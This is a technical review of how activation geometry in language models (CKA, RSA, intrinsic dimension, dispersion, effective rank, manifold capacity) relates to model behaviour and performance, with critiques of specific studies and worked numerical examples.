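
CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of vectors for the same items, using the dot products within each set. Researchers mostly use it to compare two networks, but one set can instead come from a map of the items fitted to behaviour. Rotating or uniformly rescaling either set leaves CKA unchanged, but most other invertible maps change it. Because dot products grow with the square of an activation's length, directions with high variance dominate the result.

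CKA is also too high when there are few inputs. For two unrelated sets of random activations, each with p independent coordinates of equal variance and n inputs, CKA is about p/(p + n), which is 0.84 for 4,096 coordinates and 800 inputs. The error is usually smaller for real activations because they vary mainly along fewer directions, but CKA values from samples of different sizes are still hard to compare.

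The remaining method is to fit a regression that predicts one table from the other and test it on held-out items. Researchers have to hold out whole items rather than individual pairs, because if "cup" appears in both training and test pairs, the regression can use what is peculiar to "cup". Good predictions still don't show that behaviour depends on the activations, since both could reflect a third factor such as word frequency.

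A noise ceiling also limits the score here. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) describes a three-dimensional map of 30 items, fitted to 90% of 3,600 human triplet judgments. The map predicted 75% of the remaining judgments, the same as the average rate of agreement between two people.

### Word choices and activations in eight models

*From Associations to Activations* applies these methods to a model's own choices and activations. The researchers ran over 17.5 million trials with eight instruction-tuned models and 5,000 nouns, about 12.5 million with the forced-choice word lists and 5 million with free association. They recorded each noun's activation at every layer in four settings: the prompt for each of the two tasks (without the candidate words), a question about the word's meaning, and an average over 50 sentences from the web.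 They then mean-centred the activations, measured the cosine similarity between them, and computed its Pearson correlation with behavioural similarity over 500,000 of the roughly 12.5 million noun pairs.

For comparison, they ran the same analysis with similarities from BERT, FastText and a "consensus" of models. FastText assigns each word a fixed vector based on the words that occur near it. The consensus is the average similarity between two words' activations across all layers of the other seven models. The table gives averages over models, and the correlations are also averaged over layers and settings.

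| Source of similarity | Correlation with activations | Overlap of the 5 nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus of the other models | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| FastText | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Free association | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 | 0.16 |

Forced choice matched the activations much better than free association overall, but the two did almost equally well on the five nearest neighbours, as one would expect from the sparse responses in free association. With 200 neighbours, the overlap for forced choice rose to 0.29. Forced choice had its largest advantage for abstract nouns, such as words for feelings, where the correlations differed by about 0.30, compared with 0.13 for plants, animals and food.

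A correlation of 0.43 means that forced-choice similarity accounts for about 18% of the variance in activation similarity. This correlation is an average across layers, including some where the match was poor, so it understates the match in the best layers. The average correlation was 0.46 with either task's prompt, so the match did not depend on recording activations in the prompt for the same task.

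The layer that best matched the model's behaviour depended on how the activations were collected. With the three prompts that focus on the word, the match with forced choice peaked at around 30% of the network's depth on average. With activations averaged over web sentences, it peaked at around 72%, and the average correlation was lower, at 0.35. The researchers suggest that averaging over many sentences mixes a word's senses and topics. A study that records activations at only one layer could therefore reach a different conclusion about the same model if it changed the prompt.

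### What a gain of 0.02 means

The researchers also tested whether behaviour helps to predict the activation similarity of new words. They fitted a regression on pairs from 4,000 nouns and tested it on all 499,500 pairs of the other 1,000. With FastText, BERT and the consensus as predictors, the average R² (the share of variance predicted) was 0.569. Adding both kinds of behaviour raised it to 0.587. The average gain was 0.022 from adding forced choice alone and 0.002 from adding free association alone.

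A gain this small may seem to contradict a correlation of 0.43, but it counts only what behaviour adds to the other predictors. If one predictor correlates with the target at r₁, a second at r₂, and the two predictors with each other at r₁₂, adding the second raises R² by

(r₂ − r₁r₁₂)² / (1 − r₁₂²).

With the averages for the consensus (0.74) and forced choice (0.43), the gain would be 0.18 if the two predictors were uncorrelated, but only 0.02 if they correlated at 0.40. Most of the information in the choices about a model's activations, for example that "cup" and "bowl" are similar, could therefore also be in the other models' activations. Behaviour accounts for only about 4% to 5% of the variance that the other predictors leave unexplained.

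Researchers who can't access a model's activations would estimate its geometry better by averaging the activations of open models than by running more than a million forced-choice trials. Combining the two would improve the estimate only slightly over the average alone.

The researchers conclude that forced choice carries some information specific to each model. That is plausible, but the consensus is an imperfect measure of what models share, and the choices may partly correct its errors. The largest gain they mention, 0.159 for Gemma-2-9B, came from activations averaged over web sentences, where the consensus matched activations worst. Adding a different model's choices to the regression could test this explanation. If they helped as much as the model's own choices, the gain would not be specific to the model.

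### Agreement with people in activations and answers

Other studies compare both activations and answers with human judgments. Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025), in *Cat, Rat, Meow*, used 2,539 triplets in which at least 17 people had judged which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. For each of 32 models, they found which of the two words had the higher cosine similarity to the third in the model's activations, and counted how often this matched the human majority. They also asked the instruction-tuned models which word was closer. The table shows results for some of these models, with activations taken from each model's best layer.

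| Model | Activations | Answers | Invalid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.80 | 0.44 | 4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.80 | 0.48 | 1% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.78 | 0.57 | 1% |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.79 | 0.70 | 1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0% |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.82 | 0.83 | 3% |

An individual person agreed with the majority 82% of the time on average, so even the smallest models' activations came close to human performance. These models' answers were no better than guessing, and invalid answers explain little of the gap between answers and activations. The four OpenELM models were an extreme case, with activations that scored between 0.77 and 0.81 but almost no answers in a valid format. Larger models' answers agreed with the majority more often, but agreement in the activations did not consistently depend on model size.

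Linhardt and colleagues suggest that small models may contain more knowledge than their answers reveal, and that agreement in the activations may be an approximate upper limit for agreement in the answers. In the first section's terms, the relevant difference is decodable but not expressed in this task. Choosing the best layer slightly favours the activations, but with this many triplets it can't explain a gap of 0.36. A preference for one answer position could explain part of the gap.

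A model's activthe distances and its answers can match people's choices equally often and still differ from each other. If both match people on 80% of triplets, they could match each other on anywhere from 60% to 100%, because their errors may fall on different triplets. Testing whether a model's answers follow its activations therefore requires comparing the two directly on each triplet.

The activations also poorly predicted how much people disagreed. The relative distance of the two words from the third correlated at less than 0.4 with the strength of the human majority. In the example behind the paper's title, most people judged "meow" to be closer to "cat" than "rat" is, but "rat" was closer in the activations of every pretrained model. People seem to have judged by association with cats, while the activation distances seem to reflect resemblance to cats, so it is debatable whether the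 activations are wrong.

### The same function with a different geometry

A low RSA correlation does not show that a model's behaviour is independent of its activations. The invertible-map argument implies that networks with identical outputs can have different distances between their activations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much these distances can vary in networks with two linear layers, where the activation is h = W₁x and the output is W₂h. They derived a formula for all the weights that solve a given task perfectly. Some of these solutions allow almost any arrangement of the activations. To demonstrate this, they arranged the activations for a set of items in the shape of an elephant, although the task was to place the items in a hierarchy.

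Networks with the same activations can also compute different functions, because W₂ can differ between them. When Braun and colleagues compared pairs of networks from the flexible solutions, the RSA correlations fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function.

They also found that most of the freedom in the weights disappears if random errors in the weights must change the outputs as little as possible. Errors in W₂ do more damage when the activations are long, and errors in W₁ do more damage when the weights in W₂ are large. The expected damage is proportional to the sum of the squared activations and the squared weights of W₂. For a single input x = 1 and a required output of 4, W₁ = 2 and W₂ = 2 give a sum of 4 + 4 = 8, while W₁ = 8 and W₂ = 0.5 give 64 + 0.25 = 64.25. With more dimensions, minimising the sum determines how far W₁ stretches each relevant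 direction. Only rotations and reflections remain, and these don't affect distances. Requiring tolerance to input noise or good performance on new data does not have this effect.

Braun and colleagues found that geometry can also vary without changing predictions in a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits. When they trained it from small initial weights, its activations reflected the ten classes. They then changed the weights so that the activations for 1,024 digits formed a picture of two elephants, while every training image kept its predicted class. This is a reason to doubt that geometry must reflect function. But no ordinary training process would produce such a network, so the result doesn't show that geometry usually fails to reflect function.

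### Features that take up little variance

Ordinary training can also give equally important features very different weights in the geometry. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two independent properties of 32 binary inputs. The easy property was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and the last layer computed both from the same activations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance in these activations and the hard one for only about 5%.

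Suppose the activations have one coordinate for each of the two properties, with ten times as much variance in the easy one. Each property has two values, so there are four kinds of input. The squared distance between two of them is 40 if they differ in the easy property, 4 if they differ in the hard one, and 44 if they differ in both. The model gives one answer per property, so the number of different answers is 1, 1 and 2 respectively. If RSA uses the Pearson correlation between squared distances and the number of different answers, the result over the six pairs is 0.58, even though the answers depend on both properties equally and are always correct. If the activations did not encode the hard property at all, the correlation would still be 0.50. RSA would therefore barely distinguish a network that has learned the hard property from one that has not.

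Comparisons between trained networks showed a similar pattern. Networks that computed both properties looked very similar to ones that computed only the easy property, and very different from ones that computed only the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard tasks resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs.

The gap arises partly because networks learn easy properties first. Training on the hard property first narrowed it, but it closed only when the researchers also counted all the variance related to the four relevant inputs, because a network can compute a complex property in several ways that produce different activations. Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in transformers and image networks, although some combinations of architecture, task and training method reversed them.

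One objection is that "bias" is the wrong word, because the two properties require different computations and the difference in variance affects how far one must move an activation to change the behaviour. Lampinen and colleagues sympathise with this view but reply that common analyses still lead researchers to overlook properties that the model uses. They also doubt that a different metric would easily solve the problem. For example, giving every direction equal weight would amplify noise, and only two dimensions of their network's final activations affect the answers. An output-weighted distance would ignore the other dimensions, but it would build part of the behaviour into the measure of geometry.

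### Concepts in the weak directions of the unembedding

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, report that concepts tend to lie in directions along which the rows of the unembedding matrix vary little. This is a finding about the variance of those rows, not of the activations. They studied 27 contrasts, such as male and female or a verb and its past tense, in 17 models. For each contrast, they averaged the difference between the final-layer activations of paired words. They then measured how much of this average difference lay along the unembedding's directions, adding them in order from highest to lowest variance. To account for half of its squared length, they needed directions that covered 93% of the unembedding's variance on average, compared with 76% for random vectors.

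The pattern is less universal than it appears judging by the paper's main score. The score is negative for concepts in all 17 models, which Acharya and colleagues take as a sign that concepts tend not to lie along the strong directions. But a random vector also scores below zero, because it spreads its length evenly over strong and weak directions. When concepts were compared with random vectors, two Llama models showed almost no difference, and OLMoE showed the opposite pattern. Acharya and colleagues also checked the result with linear probes, which do not rely on subtracting activations. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes scored −0.185 and random vectors −0.175, so this check adds little evidence for that model.

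Acharya and colleagues also tested what the strong directions contain. In six of eight models, a probe identified parts of speech better from the strongest 10% of directions than from the weakest 10%, but by at most about five percentage points. In three of five models, steering along the strong part of a concept vector disrupted the model's text more than steering along the weak part. They chose which steering strengths to highlight after seeing the results.

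These findings are more of a problem for distances weighted by the unembedding than for raw distances. The weighting shrinks differences along the unembedding's weak directions, but activations can still vary a lot along those directions, so raw distances may still capture the concepts. In Xu's experiments, the smallest singular directions often mattered for choosing between likely tokens, which is another reason to be cautious about weighted distances.

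### Similar activations with different answers

High similarity can also mislead. According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, different networks develop more similar activations as they improve, because they all model the same reality. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested whether models with similar activations also give similar answers. They used CKA to compare the activations of 14 language models on 800 problems in science, mathematics, common sense and popular misconceptions.

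The models' activations were more similar on problems that most of them failed (CKA of 0.90) than on problems that most of them solved (0.83). Mathematics showed the reverse, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones, and the difference was negligible for common sense. Activations were also more similar when two models gave different answers (0.95) than when they gave the same one (0.91). This small gap is less certain because CKA depends on the number of inputs, which varied between these conditions. The gap between hard and easy problems is more reliable because the two groups were of similar size and nearest-neighbour overlap also showed it.

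A comparison with untrained models counts more strongly against the hypothesis. Models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.86, compared with 0.61 after training. The untrained models had learned nothing about the problems, so their similarity must come from the architecture and the inputs. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* describes a study in which the university's researchers corrected similarity scores for biases they had identified. They found consistent evidence that models share local neighbourhoods, but not a global arrangement. This suggests that nearest-neighbour overlap may be the better measure of what networks learn in common.

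Usama and Chang also trained probes to predict from one model's activations whether it would answer correctly, and applied them to other models. The probes were right 66% of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always predicting the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probes used changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers, depending on which problems the researchers included. This is limited evidence that the models do not use information about correctness, because probes this weak may not have found it.

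An untrained copy of the model is also a useful control when comparing activations with behaviour. A researcher can correlate the copy's activations with the trained model's answers to get a baseline. If two prompts share many words, even random weights may give them similar activations, and the trained model may also answer them similarly. Only correlation above this baseline is evidence about the geometry the model has learned.

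## Whether dimension and spread predict performance

Dimension and spread each describe a set of activations with one number. If either number predicted how well a model performs, researchers could compare models without labelled test questions. Researchers have looked for this relation across prompts given to one model, checkpoints (copies of a model saved during its training), and models trained in different ways. The results depend largely on which of these they compare.

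### From image classifiers to multiple-choice questions

In 2019, Ansuini and colleagues reported that image classifiers with a lower intrinsic dimension in their last hidden layer classified more test images correctly. This is plausible because a classifier has to give every photograph of a dog the same label, so it can discard the differences between dogs. A network that discards more of this variation would have a lower dimension and might make fewer errors.

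The closest counterpart in language models is a multiple-choice question with a few fixed answers. Joshi and colleagues estimated the dimension of the last layer's MLP output at the end of each question and correlated the estimates with accuracy across models. A negative correlation means more accurate models had a lower dimension.

| Task | Six Llama models | All models above chance |
|---|---|---|
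| Sentiment (SST2) | −0.72 | −0.66 |
| Sentiment (Rotten Tomatoes) | −0.67 | −0.81 |
| News topics (AG News) | −0.71 | −0.28 |
| Causes and effects (COPA) | −0.36 | −0.02 |
| Causes and effects (COLD) | −0.20 | −0.75 |
| Exam questions, science (MMLU) | −0.31 | 0.04 |
| Exam questions, humanities (MMLU) | −0.02 | −0.09 |
| Exam questions, social sciences (MMLU) | −0.08 | 0.25 |
| Exam questions, other (MMLU) | −0.44 | 0.06 |

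How closely last-layer dimension tracks a model's ability to generalise depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the dimension is a "very weak" proxy for generalisation and that the correlation disappears among models above chance, but it stays at −0.66 or stronger on three of the nine tasks. It is not clear why the tasks differ. COPA and COLD both ask about causes and effects with two options, yet their correlations are very different.

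Six models are also too few for a stable correlation. Removing Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had the highest accuracy and the lowest dimension on SST2, would weaken the correlation from −0.72 to −0.46. Individual models can depart far from the trend. On COPA, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 85% with a dimension of 15, while Mistral-7B scored 80% with a dimension of 28.

Joshi and colleagues also applied the unembedding to every layer to see where the correct answer emerges. On the exam questions, the sharpest rise in accuracy always came after the peak in dimension. They treat this as a correlation, which is sensible because answers read out this way tend to appear late in the network, so any quantity that peaks in the middle layers would precede them.

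### Harder text and higher dimension

For ordinary text, the usual measure of performance is surprisal, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token given a probability of one half has a surprisal of 0.69. The average surprisal is the loss that training reduces, and its exponential is the perplexity, so an average surprisal of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of 7.4.

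Viswanathan and colleagues estimated the dimension of each document's activations and compared its logarithm with the document's average surprisal. In all four models they tested, the correlation was positive from the early layers onwards, so documents that were harder to predict tended to have higher-dimensional activations. All the documents had the same number of tokens, which rules out length as the explanation.

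Their account of this result has three steps, which they checked in Llama 3 8B:

1. The unembedding is a linear map, so the dimension of the logits should follow that of the last layer's activations. The logarithms of the two dimensions correlated at 0.98.
2. Logits that fill more dimensions should give probabilities with a higher entropy. The logarithm of the logits' dimension correlated with the average entropy at 0.6.
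3. Entropy is the surprisal the model expects given its own probabilities. If those probabilities are well calibrated, the two should be nearly equal over a long document, and they were.

To support the second step, Viswanathan and colleagues consider a model whose predictions are spread evenly over all possible ways of dividing probability among K tokens. Its average entropy is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K,

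which is close to ln K − 0.42 when K is large. These predictions fill K − 1 dimensions, so entropy grows with dimension. With 10 tokens the average entropy is 1.93, and with 20 it is 2.60.

In this example the dimension is tied to the number of competing tokens, but in general the two can vary separately. If we multiply every logit by 10, nearest-neighbour estimates of dimension stay the same, because they depend only on ratios of distances. But a gap of 0.4 between the logits of two tokens, which gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, becomes a gap of 4, which gives 98% and 2%. The softmax alone therefore doesn't guarantee the relation, and Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that a general proof is missing.

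They explain the correlation in early layers by noting that the dimension there correlates with the dimension in the last layer at more than 0.6. This isn't sufficient either, because if one quantity correlates at 0.6 with a second, and the second at 0.6 with a third, the first and third can have any correlation from −0.28 to 1. Some property of the text, such as a varied vocabulary, could instead raise both the dimension and the surprisal.

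### Easier text and wider spread

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, measured spread instead of dimension. They sorted 100,000 passages of 512 tokens by perplexity and divided them into groups. For each group, they computed the dispersion, the average cosine distance between the passages' final-layer activations. Groups with lower perplexity had higher dispersion, in models from the Llama, Phi, Mistral and Qwen families and for several kinds of text. In Llama-3.2-1B, the early layers showed no clear relation, but the relation became stronger with depth.

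Here easier text goes with a higher dimension, whereas Viswanathan and colleagues found higher dimensions for harder text. The two results are compatible because Viswanathan and colleagues measured the cloud of all the tokens in a single document, while the cloud here contains one activation from each of many documents.

The readout may explain why easy passages are more spread out. If a model is confident about the next token, the final activation has to give that token a much higher logit than the others, so passages with different next tokens need clearly different activations. If the model is uncertain, it may favour the same common words in many passages, so the activations for those passages can be similar. This would also explain why the relation is strongest near the output.

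Li and colleagues then tested whether dispersion is related to correct answers. They divided questions from ARC-Challenge and MMLU into those a model had answered correctly and those it had not, and drew sets of 100 with between 0% and 100% answered correctly. The average pairwise distance rose steadily with this share. However, a single question has no average pairwise distance, and the sets were formed using knowledge of which questions the model had answered correctly. To find questions that a model will probably get wrong, a researcher would have to form the sets in some other way. Li and colleagues describe dispersion as an indicator of relative difficulty rather than a calibrated estimate of accuracy.

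Dispersion is also a simpler quantity than it appears. If we divide each of N activations by its length and call the average of the results m, the average cosine distance between pairs is exactly

N/(N − 1) · (1 − ‖m‖²).

Dispersion therefore depends only on how strongly the activations share a direction. The activations (10, 1, 0), (10, −1, 0), (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1) from the earlier example of anisotropy have a dispersion of 0.013. Reducing the shared first coordinate from 10 to 5 raises the dispersion to 0.051, although the differences between the activations do not change.

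### Changes during one training run

Li and colleagues collected 500 ten-token phrases that each occur at least 100 times in a Wikipedia dataset, and took 100 passages that precede each phrase. They recorded activations for these passages at several checkpoints during the training of a Llama-3.2-1B model. As the loss fell, the 500 groups of passages moved apart, and the passages within each group also spread out from their centre. All passages in a group have the same continuation, so differences in the next token cannot explain the spread within groups. Both changes could have occurred because the direction that all activations share weakened. Measuring the distances after mean-centring would test this.

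Li and colleagues also report that perplexity improved when they added a term that pushes activations apart to the training objective. This is stronger evidence than a correlation that spread can help, but it does not imply that one can rank existing models by their spread.

Other studies of training have focused on the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which measures how evenly its singular values are distributed. Small models in the Pythia family get worse towards the end of training, a problem called saturation, which earlier work attributed to a low effective rank. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*. In Pythia-14M, the loss rose late in training, just as the effective rank fell sharply. They then trained a model of the same size in the style of OLMo, another open model family,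 matching Pythia's configuration except that attention and the MLP ran one after the other instead of in parallel. Its loss did not rise and its effective rank did not collapse.

When the OLMo model was trained on fewer tokens with a smaller batch size, its effective rank fell much further, but its loss still did not rise. A low effective rank is therefore not enough to cause saturation. The fall was more gradual than in Pythia-14M, so a sudden drop might still be a warning sign, but testing that would require more than a few training runs.

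### 108 models trained in different ways

Kulkarni and colleagues carried out the most systematic test of whether geometry predicts performance. They trained 108 OLMo-style models, 18 at each of six sizes from 4 to 75 million parameters, excluding embeddings. Models of the same size differed in batch size (the number of text sequences per training step), weight decay, learning rate, how far the learning rate fell during training, and number of training tokens (8 to 128 billion).

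The effective rank of the unembedding had a Spearman correlation of −0.70 with the loss on text like the training data, so models with a higher rank generally performed better. Among models of the same size, the correlation was between −0.61 and −0.71, so it was not due only to differences in size. But there were many exceptions. Among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, the effective rank ranged from 40% to 80% of its maximum. Among the smallest models with a loss of about 6.5, it ranged from 10% to 80%.

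The training settings account for much of this pattern:

- **Batch size:** Larger batches gave a higher effective rank, but the loss was lowest at intermediate sizes. Kulkarni and colleagues think that frequent tokens dominate small batches and push the rows of the unembedding in similar directions.
- **Weight decay:** A stronger penalty on large weights also gave a higher rank. The two smallest models nevertheless performed best with a weak penalty, while larger ones benefited from a moderately stronger one.
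- **Learning rate:** When the learning rate fell only to 10% of its peak rather than to 1% or zero, the rank was higher and the loss was worse.
- **Training tokens:** Models trained on more tokens had both a higher rank and a lower loss, which helps to explain the overall correlation. They also used larger batches, so the higher rank may not come from the additional text.

The table shows the correlations with loss before and after controlling for these settings. The last column shows how much R² on held-out models changes after adding the metric to a baseline that uses model size, computation and training tokens. This change can be negative because adding an uninformative predictor makes predictions for new models slightly worse.

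| Metric | Correlation with loss | After controls | Change in R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of the unembedding | −0.70 | −0.13 | −0.003 |
| Average cosine between unembedding rows | 0.60 | −0.17 | 0.001 |
| Isotropy of the unembedding | −0.24 | −0.28 | 0.029 |
| Effective rank of the activations | 0.77 | −0.12 | 0.009 |
| Average cosine between activations | 0.39 | −0.03 | −0.001 |

Isotropy measures how evenly the rows point in all directions. It was the only metric with a statistically significant correlation after the controls, but on computer code its correlation with the loss was only −0.16 and no longer significant. For the effective rank of the unembedding, Kulkarni and colleagues report a correlation of −0.13 in one place and −0.26 in another, without explaining the difference. Both are far weaker than the original correlation. At the largest model size, the correlation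 remained at −0.48, but with only 18 models.

These controls are very strict because the training settings largely determine the effective rank. Holding the settings constant leaves little variation in rank to correlate with performance, and it would also remove any improvement that a setting produced by raising the rank. The results show that effective rank adds little information about performance once the training settings are known, but they don't show that it has no effect. The exceptions are clearer evidence against using effective rank to compare models, because they include models with similar loss and very different ranks.

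The rank did seem to matter when Kulkarni and colleagues quantised the models, which means storing their weights at lower precision. Some of the smallest models had performed well despite an extremely low rank, but got much worse after quantisation. The relation was less consistent among the largest models.

The study has two important limits as evidence about activation geometry. Its largest model has only 75 million parameters, far fewer than the models in most of the studies above, and it mainly examines a weight matrix, the unembedding. Kulkarni and colleagues examined activations only as a secondary check, at the last token in the final layer, and did not estimate their intrinsic dimension. The effective rank of these activations varied much less than that of the unembedding and had the opposite correlation with loss, so the rank of the weights cannot be used in place of the rank of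 the activations.

Li and colleagues obtained a much better result with a measure tailored to one task. For nine Qwen models, they added the average distance between the unembedding rows for digits to the average distance between those rows and the rows for everyday words. The sum had a rank correlation above 0.95 with accuracy on a mathematics benchmark. The models differed in size and amount of mathematical training, which could affect both the sum and the accuracy. Li and colleagues recommend the measure only as a rough filter within one model family.

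### Text length and the measuring model

Even a correctly calculated metric can reflect something other than the property of interest. In *Geometric Metrics and LLMs*, Yusupov, Antipina and colleagues (2026) examined eight metrics proposed for judging text quality without a reference answer. They had eight language models write or rewrite texts, ran these texts through six models, not necessarily different from the first eight, and computed each metric from the activations.

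The main problem was that the texts differed in length. Human texts averaged 135 tokens, while some models averaged up to 250 when given only a title. The Schatten norm, a measure of the overall size of the activations, and one estimator of intrinsic dimension both had correlations above 0.7 with length on these texts. One common version of the Schatten norm is the square root of the sum of all squared activation entries, so going from 135 to 250 tokens raises it by 36% even if the activations are otherwise similar. Dimension estimates can also change with length, because they depend on the number of points and a longer text provides more.

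Yusupov and colleagues therefore used linear regression to subtract the part of each metric that length predicted. The Schatten norm and two of the dimension estimators then lost most of their ability to distinguish the models that had written the texts. The share of variance in effective rank due to the writing model fell only from 18% to 16%.

After this correction, no metric was a good guide to general text quality. The clearest remaining correlation, about 0.54, was between two dimension estimators and lexical diversity (the number of different words relative to text length). This supports the idea that a varied vocabulary contributed to the relation between dimension and surprisal. Yusupov and colleagues found no such relation with perplexity, but they calculated perplexity with GPT-2 rather than with the model whose activations they measured. Their texts were also much shorter, and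 they averaged each metric over all layers, which may have hidden a relation in the middle layers.

The choice of measuring model mattered even more for human texts, accounting for between 88% and 97% of the variance in a metric across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A dimension of 12 in one model and 15 in another is therefore weak evidence by itself about the text or about which model is better.

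Prompt length may also have affected another result of Viswanathan and colleagues. They trained a linear classifier to recognise malicious prompts from their dimension at each layer, using prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens. It was right 92% of the time on a dataset of attempts to bypass a model's safety rules. On prompts of 100 to 500 tokens from the same dataset, tested in bands of 100 tokens, it was right only 59% to 68% of the time. The whole drop may be because dimension is harder to estimate for shorter prompts. But the classifier may also have relied on differences in length, which the narrow bands mostly remove. A test on long prompts of equal length would show whether it did.

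When Yusupov and colleagues added the metrics to ordinary text statistics, accuracy at identifying which of six models had written a text rose from 69% to 78%. This shows that the activations contain information about the text beyond those statistics, but not that the metrics predict how well a model performs.

### Why the comparisons disagree

The relation between dimension and performance across prompts can reverse when one compares models. Suppose three prompts have dimensions of 8, 10 and 12 and surprisals of 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 in one model, and dimensions of 10, 12 and 14 and surprisals of 1.8, 2.3 and 2.8 in a second. Each model predicts worse on prompts with a higher dimension, but the second model, which has the higher average dimension, predicts better on average.

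When researchers compare prompts within one model, the weights stay the same, so any relation between geometry and performance must come from differences in the text. The findings on surprisal and dispersion come from such comparisons and are the most consistent positive evidence. They can help identify text that is difficult for a given model, but they do not justify choosing one model over another because its activations have a lower dimension or wider spread.

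Checkpoints of one run share an architecture and training settings, but many properties change together as training proceeds. Anything that rises steadily will correlate with a falling loss, whether or not it contributes to the improvement. The OLMo run in which the rank fell without raising the loss is therefore more informative than another run in which rank and loss changed together.

It is hardest to tell whether dimension and spread predict performance when comparing models trained differently, because a training setting can change the geometry and the performance for separate reasons. This comparison matters most for choosing between models, but the evidence for it is the weakest.

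### What a single number leaves out

Suppose a researcher records activations for 1,000 prompts and then randomly reassigns them, so that the activation for "cup" now belongs to "guitar". The intrinsic dimension, effective rank and dispersion stay the same, because none of them depends on which activation belongs to which prompt. But the same readout would now give the wrong answer for most prompts. These measures therefore cannot show whether the model distinguishes a cup from a glass, or a true statement from a false one.

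Averaging also hides changes in individual pairs. There are 499,500 pairs among 1,000 prompts, and moving the activation for "cup" onto the one for "glass" affects only 999 of them. If the two were already close, the dispersion would barely change, but the model could no longer make different final predictions for the two prompts. Overall accuracy also hides differences, since two models that both score 80% can fail on entirely different questions. So even a strong correlation between dimension and accuracy would not show which distinctions a model makes.

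## Predicting confusions from closeness and overlap

Distances between particular activations allow a more specific prediction than a single measure of dimension or spread. A model should confuse two inputs if their activations are very close together, and two classes if their clouds of activations overlap.

Suppose the activations for "cup" and "glass" form two round Gaussian clouds of equal size, with centres 2 standard deviations apart. The best linear boundary runs halfway between the centres and misclassifies the 15.9% of activations that fall on the wrong side. If the centres are a distance Δ apart and the standard deviation along the line between them is σ, the error is Φ(−Δ/(2σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Tripling σ in this example raises the error to 36.9%, while tripling the spread in all perpendicular directions has no effect.

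The halfway boundary is no longer best if the scatter along the line correlates with scatter in another direction. With a correlation of 0.8 and equal scatter in both directions, a tilted boundary can use the second direction to cancel much of the noise, reducing the error from 15.9% to 4.8%. How often a model confuses two classes therefore depends on its readout as well as on the clouds.

### How many classes a linear boundary can separate

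Real classes rarely form Gaussian clouds, and a model usually has to separate many of them. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) calculates how many classes of any shape a linear boundary can separate. The theory treats the responses to all versions of an object, such as a dog seen from every angle, as one set of points called a manifold. It considers P manifolds in a space with N coordinates, each assigned at random to one of two groups. When P and N are large, a linear boundary that separates the two groups almost always exists if P/N is below a critical value, called the manifold capacity (α), and almost never exists if P/N is above it.

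If each manifold is a single point, the capacity is 2. If each extends without limit in D directions, it is 2/(1 + 2D). Manifolds of finite size lie in between:

2/(1 + 2D) ≤ α ≤ 2.

With 4,096 coordinates and D = 10, a boundary could separate 8,192 single points but only about 390 unlimited manifolds.

The exact value depends on what Chung and colleagues call anchor points, the points that hold the best boundary in place. Points deep inside a cloud don't affect the boundary. The theory defines a radius and a dimension from the anchor points, and the capacity is close to that of round balls with the same radius and dimension. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) uses a later version of the theory, in which

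α = Ψ(1 + 1/R²)/D,

where R is the effective radius, D the effective dimension and Ψ a third geometric measure. If the other terms stay the same, halving the dimension doubles the capacity, and increasing the radius from 1 to 2 lowers it by 37.5%.

Capacity is one number for a whole set of classes, so it can't show which two a model will confuse. It is also calculated for the best possible boundary, which may differ from the one the model's own readout uses.

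### Errors when learning from a few examples

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, derived a formula for one pair of classes. A simple learner receives m examples of each class, averages their activations, and assigns each new input to the class with the nearer average. The predicted error for class a is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds the signal-to-noise ratio. If both classes have the same radius, this ratio is

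SNR = ½s² / √(1/(Dm) + s²f_b/m + s²f_a).

The terms have the following meanings:

- **Signal (s):** the distance between the two centres divided by the radius, which is the square root of a class's total variance.
- **Dimension (D):** the participation ratio of class a.
- **Overlap (s²f):** the part of the scatter that points along the line between the centres. Here f_a and f_b are the shares of each class's variance in that direction.

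When the radii differ, the numerator has an extra term, which shrinks as the number of examples grows. With unlimited examples, the ratio becomes s/(2√f_a). If the centres are 2 standard deviations apart, this gives 15.9%, as in the opening example.

The table shows the predicted error when the centres are half a radius apart.

| Dimension | Examples per class | Variance along the line | Predicted error |
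|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 0% | 2.4% |
| 50 | 1 | 0% | 18.8% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 18.8% |
| 50 | 5 | 2% | 10.6% |
| 50 | Unlimited | 2% | 3.9% |

Even a small overlap can matter more than a large change in the number of examples, because adding examples does not remove the scatter of the new input.

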